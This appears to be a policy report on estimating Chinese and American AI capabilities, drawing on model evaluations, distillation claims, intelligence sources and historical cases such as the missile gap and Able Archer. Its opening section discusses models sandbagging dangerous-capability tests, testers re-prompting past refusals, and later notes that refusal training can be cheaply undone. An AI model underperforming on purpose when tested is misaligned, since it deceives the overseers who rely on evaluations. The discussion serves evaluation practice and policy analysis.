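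Even a published model might be sandbagging. Its developer could have trained it to fail questions about designing viruses, for example, and a model could also underperform without its developer's knowledge if it detected that it was being tested. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has trained a model to sandbag. Companies selling a model want it to look good, so they have little reason to hide its general ability. They have more reason to hide one dangerous skill, especially if a high score would bring sanctions or break an agreement.

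CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. This would reveal a fault in how CAISI ran the model, but not a weakness that Z.ai had deliberately built in, if the published scores reflected it. To look for such a weakness in an open-weight model, testers can train it briefly on correct answers. If its score rises sharply after a handful of examples, the model probably had the skill already.

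A refusal can look like a lack of ability too. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined UK AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. If they had counted each refusal as a failure, they would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

Users can also make a model more capable after its release by connecting it to search tools and specialised software, or by running many copies at once. UK AISI says its results probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to maximise their performance. The House committee cites public reports that the person who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese AI hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A test of the DeepSeek model alone might not have shown that it was capable enough for this.

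An attacker can also keep trying. If Kimi K3 completes UK AISI's network attack once in ten attempts, it would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Attempts can be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long run against the network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. On a real network, however, early failures might alert the defenders, which cannot happen in the test.

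Further training can make a model's test results out of date within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to KrASIA, the company said the new model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, although the base model was the same. Z.ai attributed the change to more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. No test of GLM-5.2 could have shown how much the model would improve with more training.

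Testers can measure only the abilities they think to test. CAISI's overall scores cover hacking, software, science, mathematics and, in the DeepSeek evaluation, abstract puzzles. They leave out persuasion, military planning and the ability to do AI research. CNAS noted that DeepSeek's R1 had scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, against 22.6 per cent for the human comparison group. Without such a test, a government would have had little reason to suspect that a model known for mathematics and code could do this well in virology.

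### When a model has learned from a rival's

A model distilled from an American model's answers may do very well on the kinds of task those answers covered, even if its makers could not have reached that level alone. It may do worse on unfamiliar tasks, and its makers may not know how to produce the next advance. An analyst who sees only the test scores might overestimate how quickly they could advance on their own.

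*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the FBI, the NSA and CISA, the American cyber defence agency, issued a joint warning in September 2026 accusing Chinese AI companies of using distillation against American frontier models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party said federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. The committees concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on what the developers took.

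Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The laboratories have an interest in denying it, but the accusations also draw partly on information from interested parties, their American competitors. The committees also consulted those competitors and have published a recommendation to "build the American alternative". Some of the committees' evidence is in a classified annex.

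Showing that a company copied outputs is much easier than showing how much it gained. Measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied material, and comparing the two. Outsiders can't do this, so they look for indirect signs. One is a model that does well on familiar public tests and badly on new ones, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did. Another is weakness in areas where American models refuse to answer and so leave little to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in writing exploits. However, a company that copied nothing would produce the first sign if it trained heavily on the public tests, and the second if it didn't try to teach its model hacking.

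There are also signs that Chinese laboratories do real research. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* stresses how much China depends on the United States, but still calls DeepSeek's work revolutionary for getting more out of fewer chips. A company can't learn to do that just from another model's answers. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests, but it used the developers' listed prices, and the House committee says that Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support. Chinese laboratories most likely both copy and invent, though nobody outside them knows how much of each they do.

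How much of a Chinese model's skill was copied matters more for forecasting than for defending a power grid, because a copied skill does as much damage as an original one. If copying is essential, American developers can slow China down by blocking it, and Chinese laboratories will struggle to take the lead. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies tightened their defences. But the US government had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, so if Chinese progress slows, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

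### Finding out about an internal model

An agency can learn about an internal model only from evidence inside the laboratory or from traces the work leaves outside it. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, in different ways.

An employee could tell an agency whether a stronger model exists, when the company plans to release it and whether the company skipped any safety tests. But most engineers work on one part of a system and hear about the rest from colleagues. They may also believe their employer's figures. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with models two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one eight months old, so an engineer who repeated the company's result in good faith could have led an agency to underestimate the model's lag by six months. An engineer who lied, or who worked for China's security service, could mislead the agency even more.

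Leaks to journalists are useful for learning about failures, which companies seldom announce. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases for lack of chips, and one from The Information that DeepSeek was having trouble with the new barriers to distillation. If these reports are true, the public gap between American and Chinese models may soon widen. But a story about shortages helps both a company that wants cheaper chips from its government and an American official who wants to defend export controls. Analysts can at least check whether the next release comes late.

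Scientific papers give the most detail, and Chinese laboratories publish a lot. Epoch AI labels its estimates of the compute used to train several Chinese open-weight models "confident" or "likely", but has no estimate for many closed American models. A paper can show which methods a laboratory has mastered and is therefore likely to be using in its internal model. But the paper may describe work finished many months earlier, or a method the laboratory has already dropped. When a team stops publishing, analysts can't easily tell whether it has found something important or lost its best people.

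Procurement and company records show who is spending and earning money on AI. A military tender might name the task an AI system must do and the company that won the contract, though the buyer may be asking for more than anyone can deliver. Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, and CAISI's report gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million. An agency could use such figures to judge whether a company could afford a very large training run, but a company with modest sales could still train a large model if the state paid for the chips.

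Intercepted messages might include a launch date, or an argument between managers about disappointing results. They are often more candid than anything a company publishes, but they lack context. "The new version beats the target by ten points" means little to an analyst who doesn't know the target or the test. Managers also exaggerate to their superiors in private as well as in public, and people who suspect they are being monitored may say things to influence the listener.

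Access to a laboratory's network could give an agency both test results and the model itself, which the agency could then run as CAISI runs published models. No other source comes as close to establishing what an internal model can do. But even if none of the files are planted, a laboratory may have a dozen unfinished versions on its servers, and the one with the best score may be a failed experiment that learned the answers to the test.

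An analyst who has an engineer's account, a leaked story and an intercepted message may have less evidence than it seems, because all three might go back to the same slide from one company meeting. The analyst would be better off with one account of what the model can do and separate evidence that the company is acting on that capability, such as an unexpected order for chips to serve new customers.

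### How past estimates have done

An estimate errs high if it overstates Chinese AI capabilities and low if it understates them. The American agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 can't be scored this way because it gave no figure for the gap between American and Chinese AI. China could be the United States' most capable competitor whether it was three weeks or three years behind.

The forecasters of 2023 did fairly well. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought that China's AI was less impressive than it looked, and Epoch's index has shown an American model in the lead ever since. Hannas and Chang doubted that the lead would last long, and Epoch has measured it at as little as four months. Someone who considered only the first argument would have underestimated China's AI, as officials did before DeepSeek surprised them, while those who declared in January 2025 that China had caught up overestimated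 it.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had drawn praise in Silicon Valley for matching models such as Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, it performed at the level of older models, so its early admirers had overestimated it.

Andrew Strait, an official at Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a more careful estimate that month. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that he thought open models might be only five to seven months behind, and could soon have hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos Preview dated from April, so his estimate implied a match between September and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and claimed a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI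 had measured for Mythos Preview. If the claim is accurate, Strait slightly overestimated the gap.

GLM-5.3 also led the House committee to say that people can no longer assume China is six months behind in cyber capabilities. The committee relied on an American developer, which reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That is a gap of about five months, only one month less than the committee says people can no longer assume. GLM-5.3 was further behind the newest American models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Mythos 5 a score of 78 per cent on ExploitBench. Z.ai's model was slightly ahead on a test of finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

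Forecasts that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead have not come true so far. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that one will reach first place on a major leaderboard, such as Artificial Analysis. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered the Chinese scores a little, but this is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

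Judging Chinese capabilities from Kimi K3 could lead to estimates that were too high or too low. On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy as being at a crossroads because of China's advances. The next day, the joint assessment showed that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. Anyone who had concluded from the release that China had caught up was wrong about cyber, though the testers ran only a small set of tests and did not measure K3's other abilities. But treating K3's 32 per cent on ExploitBench as the limit of what Chinese developers could do would have underestimated them, since Z.ai claimed 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 within a month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 capable enough to justify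 holding back its parameters for two weeks of safety work.

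## How governments have acted on estimates of rivals' weapons

The AI race is too recent, and intelligence about it too secret, to show whether leaders act differently once they have an accurate estimate of a rival. But governments have been correcting their estimates of other weapons since the 1940s. In five well-known cases, outsiders can now compare what leaders believed about a rival with the facts, and see what the leaders did once they learned those facts.

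### The German atomic bomb

For most of the Second World War, the staff of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, firmly believed they were racing Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the Alsos Mission*. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence on German work and assumed that German physicists were as able as his own. His warning helped him argue for a bigger American effort.

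He was largely right about the physicists but wrong about their government. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and their scientists continued small-scale reactor research. The Germans also misjudged the Americans. Time reported that Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who later investigated the German programme, told senators that its scientists had thought the Allies were even further from a bomb than they themselves were.

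British intelligence was the first to see that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 it had found no sign of the factories a bomb would need, and it could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the British discovery to the summer of 1943 and says that the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote that he could not treat the British view as final until someone had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material, a standard of proof that spies can rarely meet.

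The proof came from Alsos, a mission under Groves's command that followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize laboratories, papers and scientists. In November 1944 its members found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reports that Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called the evidence irrefutable and noted that it came eight months before the first American test.

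The project went on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, because Germany had no bomb. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that once he knew this, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

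Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than he suggested. The biographer Andrew Brown argues that Rotblat left partly because the British pushed him out (Wellerstein, 2012, *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*). Groves worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home, and the head of the British team could avoid a quarrel by removing those who were not British. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and his wife was trapped in Poland.

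Rotblat asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Many may not have learned the news about Germany in time. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit the spread of that news to keep the scientists working.

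A government can have good reasons to finish a programme that it would not have started with better information. Suppose a weapon costs 100 to build, and is worth 150 to a government if a rival is building one too, but only 30 if not. If the government learns at the outset that no rival is building one, it will not start. If it learns this after spending 80, it will continue, because another 20 gets it a weapon worth 30. Correcting a mistaken estimate therefore has much more effect early in a programme than late. If the Americans had believed the British in 1943, they would have had about two years left to reconsider.

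By late 1944 the bomb also had other purposes, mainly the war with Japan. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though no other witness has confirmed this. People who had joined a race against Hitler were now working on a weapon for use against someone else, and few had been asked whether they agreed.

Hastings-Woodhouse says mistaken fears of rivals led the Manhattan Project to accept what some physicists saw as a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. But Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945, so fear of Germany can't explain why the project's leaders accepted that risk, though it may explain why the project moved so fast in its early years.

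### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA estimated that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and five days later the Soviet Union tested a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that further analysis had made the forecasts more precise but less accurate.

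The analysts had expected a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviet bomb program. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts also assumed that the Soviets would take as long over each step as the Americans had. But the Soviets knew that a bomb was possible, had German specialists, and had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Until at least 1950, the CIA did not believe that the spying had helped them.

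There was good evidence against the shortage. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month. Shipping papers showed some of the calcium going to a known uranium plant near Moscow.

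In June 1947 the analysts concluded from the calcium that the Soviets seemed to be building two reactors to make plutonium for bombs. They dismissed the idea because they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore to supply such reactors. The calcium was evidence that this estimate was too low, and the Soviets were in fact already mining usable uranium in the Urals. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, may have been more comfortable with geological data than with a spy's report.

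The United States discovered the test through luck and good preparation. Its network for detecting foreign nuclear tests had begun routine operation only in spring 1949. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. All 111 of the network's earlier alerts had natural causes (Burr, 2009). Laboratories dated the explosion to the last days of August. On 20 September, a separate group of CIA analysts who had lost touch with the scientific work issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

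President Truman announced the news three days later. In *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R.*, Truman (1949) said the American people were "entitled to be informed" of atomic developments as far as national security allowed. The CIA's director told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. That was true of the earliest date it had given, but not of the date it had called most probable. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In April, partly in response to the Soviet test, officials proposed a very large rise in military spending in a paper called NSC 68. Truman did not approve the paper until after North Korea invaded the South.

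This is roughly what Stalin had wanted to avoid. Burr writes that the Soviet leaders kept their bomb secret to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its nuclear work. Learning about the bomb did make the United States speed up, but Washington could not have remained unaware for long that a hostile government had one. Nobody knows what it would have done with an accurate forecast in 1947. It might have tried harder to agree on international controls, or started on the hydrogen bomb two years sooner.

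The same CIA office did better at judging whether the Soviets would attack. From 1946 to 1949 it repeatedly told the government that an attack on the West was unlikely, however threatening the Soviets looked. Steury cites a CIA historian who thinks this was accurate and helped to restrain Western responses. The CIA still abolished the office in 1950. Under its successors, the timing of the Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 shocked Washington again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

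### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Over the next year, American analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. The table gives later estimates of how many the Soviets would have, or did have, ready to launch in 1961. The 1960 figures come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

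| Date of estimate | Main or CIA estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, for mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, for mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" to 125 across the agencies | |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Agreed with main estimate | About 50 |

The true number was about four. The forecasts made in August 1960 for mid-1963 were even further apart, with the Army and Navy expecting 200 launchers, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700.

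The agencies differed so much because they had almost nothing to count. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (available from the State Department), analysts admitted that they could not identify any operational launch site away from the test range. They relied partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. For example, they calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple America's bomber bases, but conceded that the answer depended too heavily on their assumptions to be reliable.

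Army intelligence objected that analysts had looked for missile sites and found none. It argued that this was evidence against a large Soviet force, and that dismissing it as inconclusive would lead to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army was right, but each service's estimate also suited its budget. The two competed for money, and a large Soviet missile force was an argument for more Air Force missiles and bombers. Air Force officers may have sincerely believed their figure, since they also thought that Moscow wanted outright superiority and would build as many missiles as that required.

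Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles he didn't have, whereas Stalin had hidden his bomb. Khrushchev may have hoped to deter an attack cheaply. But his boasts also gave American politicians a reason to demand more missiles. One of them, John Kennedy, made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

Corona, the first American satellite to photograph the Soviet Union, returned its first film in August 1960. A year later, analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely. They had learned to recognise launch sites by comparing them with the Soviet test range, and could confirm that many suspected sites held no missiles. In a secret estimate on 21 September 1961, the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision". The State Department published the estimate decades later as *Strength and Deployment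 of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors removed most mentions of the sources, but historians give Corona most of the credit. Gresham adds that some of the information came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

The new evidence lowered the figures, but it also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Khrushchev's threats against Britain and France were therefore credible, even though his threats against the United States were empty.

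The Air Force did not accept the revision. It still counted about 50 ICBM launchers and forecast 250 by mid-1963, while the main estimate forecast 75 to 125. But the Kennedy administration believed the lower figure, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that America was well ahead. Some historians think this disclosure helped persuade Khrushchev to put medium-range missiles in Cuba the following year, since they were a quick way to threaten American cities.

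The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The correction may still have helped to limit the number, because the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and missiles, had pressed for some 10,000, according to Gresham. The government also had a serious reason to keep building, since the September estimate predicted that Soviet numbers would rise significantly from late 1962. But the programme continued even though the gap that had helped to sell it to the public had been found not to exist.

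The Soviet Union then expanded its force, and by October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. American analysts, who had overestimated Soviet missiles around 1960, underestimated this buildup. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that their forecasts in the 1960s failed to allow for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the American force. The two errors were connected, because the Soviets were partly responding to missiles that America had built after overestimating the Soviet force.

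### Soviet biological weapons

In 1972, three years after the United States gave up its germ weapons programme, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. But the Soviets enlarged their own programme. From the early 1970s a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, developed weapons from plague, anthrax and other diseases alongside real medical products. Including the military laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments mostly believed that the Soviets had only a limited programme left, if any.

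In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Several respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Satellites could photograph Soviet biological institutes, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

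The West learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described the organisation, its cover and his own institute's work. As with the Bitterfeld calcium, an insider supplied information that analysts could not get from a distance, but this time his listeners believed him.

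Britain and the United States did not restart their own germ-weapon programmes in response. They complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, partly to avoid weakening him or endangering other arms-control agreements. In January 1991 British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where their hosts hid what they could. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Visits to civilian sites continued for a while, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

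Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that a government can learn of a rival's dangerous programme without copying it. But restraint was easy because the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence and had long since decided it didn't need germ weapons, and by 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing. An AI system that promised large economic and military benefits would be much harder to forgo.

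The Soviets had misjudged the Americans too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had taken for granted that the United States had a secret programme of its own. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites as part of the exchange and found nothing. He emigrated to the United States the next year. The American government had truthfully said that it had stopped, but for two decades this had not convinced people like him.

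### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and American missiles that could reach the country within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Western officials knew they had no plan to attack, and most assumed that Soviet leaders knew this too, so they took Soviet talk of war for propaganda.

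Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for MI6, told the British that since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been running an operation called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Moscow had told its officers to watch for lights burning late in government offices and to report the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Gordievsky said many officers did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because headquarters had asked for them. These reports then made headquarters more alarmed.

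Margaret Thatcher took the reports seriously and asked officials how to reduce the danger that Moscow would misread Western intentions and overreact. They proposed telling the Soviets in advance about exercises that involved nuclear weapons. American agencies were more doubtful, and judged in a special estimate of May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that much of the alarm was meant to influence Western opinion.

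Ronald Reagan seems to have been less sure. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that America ought to tell them it had no such intention. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. It is unclear how much Gordievsky's reports influenced him. A briefing on American nuclear war plans and a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had also recently disturbed him.

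Historians still disagree about how close the danger was. A 1990 review of the secret evidence by a board of presidential advisers, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones makes a similar case in *Able Archer 83* (2016). Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), largely from Eastern European archives, that Soviet intelligence knew it was only an exercise and that Moscow was not close to striking first. The evidence for general Soviet anxiety is better than the evidence that anyone nearly ordered an attack in those few days.

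One decision during the exercise suggests that more information is not always safer. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, learned that some Soviet aircraft had gone on alert and advised against raising the American alert in return. The presidential board thought he was right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told him how frightened the Soviets might be. Fuller intelligence might not have changed a cautious officer's advice, but it might have led a nervous one to put his own forces on alert and confirm Moscow's fears.

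### Why corrections worked differently

The argument that better intelligence allows more time for safety depends mostly on corrections like those of 1944 and 1961, when a government learns that its rival is further behind than it feared. In both cases leaders accepted the correction, but the weapons programme continued. This is evidence against the argument, but the circumstances weaken it. The news about Germany came late in the war, when Japan had become the target. The news about Soviet missiles came with a credible forecast that many more were on the way. Neither government could choose, as an AI laboratory might, to spend a few extra months on tests and still finish first.

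How quickly governments found their mistakes depended heavily on how visible the weapons programs were. An ICBM of that period needed a large launch site, so once satellites had passed over enough of the country, the argument was largely settled within a year or so. Biopreparat worked indoors with ordinary equipment, and the West misjudged it for about 17 years after the treaty. The Soviet bomb fell between these cases, because its explosion left traces that anyone with the right filters could collect, but they came too late to help forecast it.

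Some institutions also had something to gain from a high estimate, as the Air Force did in 1960. Groves ran both the American bomb project and the search for the German one, an arrangement that Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AI project to avoid. KGB officers had careers to protect. But removing such interests would not have been enough to make the estimates accurate. In 1947 no powerful lobby in Washington wanted the CIA to underestimate the Soviet bomb, but it did because its analysts trusted one kind of evidence too much. In 1961 the agencies with an interest in a low figure were closer to the truth than the one with an interest in a high figure, but on another question the reverse could easily have been true.

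Secrecy mattered most after a government had discovered its mistake. Groves could keep the Manhattan Project's scientists from debating the news that Germany had no atomic bomb because few of them had heard it. In 1990 London and Washington hid what Pasechnik had told them about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which let Gorbachev act without public humiliation but also let him avoid answering publicly. In 1949 Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, and public fear made higher military spending easier to defend. Publication therefore doesn't reliably lead to restraint, but it does let people outside the government ask whether a programme is still needed, which almost nobody could do in 1944.

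### What AI shares with these cases

These five cases are famous because they involved a serious mistake or a near disaster, so they don't show how often knowledge changes behaviour. Correct estimates that lead to no action attract less attention. The CIA's accurate view of Soviet intentions in the late 1940s, for example, is much less well known than its error over the bomb. Four of the cases also involve the same two rivals and probably affected one another. Analysts who remembered what had happened to the office that misjudged Stalin's bomb programme had good reason to avoid low estimates of his successor's missiles. To find out how often knowledge changes behaviour, historians would need a list of all the important estimates over some period, right and wrong, and the decisions that followed each, but many of those estimates are still secret.

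The cases are more useful for showing what to look for. AI resembles the Manhattan Project in how much its builders have already spent. If an agency found that China was two years behind, American companies would still own their data centres and want to use them. They also have paying customers, so the race with China is not their only reason to build, and they might not slow down if it ended.

The mistake over the Soviet bomb is perhaps the closest parallel for analysts of foreign AI. Like uranium then, advanced chips are now scarce and foreign governments restrict their export, so analysts may be tempted to infer from the shortage what a rival cannot have done. But a rival that knows something is possible, and has access to some of the leader's methods, may achieve it with less than the leader needed. Analysts can test a rival's published models, but they might disbelieve an unexpected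 clue about an internal one, as happened with the calcium from Bitterfeld.

AI resembles the missile gap in that satellites can count its large sites, and some companies and officials benefit from a close race. But counting missiles gave analysts a fairly good measure of what the Soviets could do with them, while counting chips tells analysts much less about the models. This makes AI more like biological weapons. The same building can be used for permitted and forbidden work, the important results may exist only as files, and a government may depend on a defector like Pasechnik to learn about them.

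The 1983 Able Archer exercise shows the risk of ordering intelligence agencies to look for signs of a particular threat. Officers told to look for a secret foreign AGI project will find apparent signs of one even if none exists, because large chip orders, sudden silence from researchers and tighter security also occur for innocent reasons. The exercise also showed that a government may need to know what its rival fears as well as what its rival can build. NATO knew it was not planning to attack, so many of its officials found it hard to imagine that anyone in Moscow thought it might be.

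## What other governments can know about American AI

The danger of an AI race depends on what both sides believe, so the US government has reason to care how accurate China's estimates of American AI are. Chinese analysts can learn much more about American AI from public sources than American analysts can learn about Chinese AI. But Chinese analysts would struggle to find out what American labs have built and not disclosed, and would find it even harder to confirm that a lab had stopped work.

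### What Beijing can read

American developers usually publish a new model's test scores, along with a safety report on how well it performed dangerous tasks such as hacking. Developers decide what to leave out of their own reports, but US government testing provides a useful check. When the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how far Chinese models trailed American ones, it published the scores for both.

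Chinese analysts can also test American models. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models. Testing closed models requires an account, and Chinese developers accused of distillation are said to have opened many accounts under false names. Asking a few thousand test questions would attract much less attention than collecting the millions of answers a developer needs for training.

Building plans are even easier to find out, because permits such as those Epoch AI uses are online and listed companies tell investors how much they will spend. A Chinese analyst could therefore estimate an American laboratory's compute from better records than an American analyst has for China.

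One published example is *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for safety's sake, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. The newspaper compared these statements with news of what the companies were doing. It found that they were speeding up work on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares, and concluded that the real motive for the statements was to stay dominant. Comparing statements with spending is a sensible method, but companies order chips and electricity years ahead, so a laboratory could sincerely slow its research this month and still take delivery of a data centre it ordered in 2024.

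### China's system for following foreign science

China has a large science-monitoring system for reading this material. Hannas and Chang, who estimate its staff at about 100,000, told senators that it dates from 1956 and uses only open sources. It is separate from China's spy agencies, serves local as well as national government, and has direct access to the officials who make science policy.

That figure comes from a 2019 article by Zeng Jianxun in the *Journal of the China Society for Scientific and Technical Information* about how the *qingbao* profession should develop. Hannas and Chang point out that the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", so the total may include many librarians and database staff whom an American would not call analysts. Hannas and his colleagues had used a lower figure of 60,000 in an earlier proposal, and the difference may reflect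 a different definition as much as later growth.

Neither figure shows how many people follow American AI. If one in a hundred did, that would be 600 to 1,000 people. Hannas and Chang thought fewer than 100 Americans could study Chinese science of any kind in Chinese. Even if the headline number is inflated, the system is probably much better staffed than anything in Washington, but that doesn't mean its estimates are accurate. Hannas and Chang say it lets China avoid surprises, but they admired it and wanted Congress to fund an American equivalent.

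### What Beijing cannot easily see

American companies use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes release them only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. A restricted release is less secret than an internal model because employees at each customer can describe what the model did. CAISI also later published one of Mythos's hacking scores. But a foreign government could not run its own tests without getting into a customer's account.

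It is harder for a rival government to be sure that American AI poses no threat than to estimate what a known model can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the rival would have to believe both that the American systems it knows about are not a threat and that there are no others. To rule out other systems, it might need to track large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Even the known systems are hard to verify, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The rival would need evidence that nobody had done so since the last inspection.

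The Washington Times (2025) quoted Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, saying of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He added that Americans should always assume this. The advice may be prudent, but a Chinese analyst who applied it to the United States would assume that American laboratories were holding back whatever the evidence showed.

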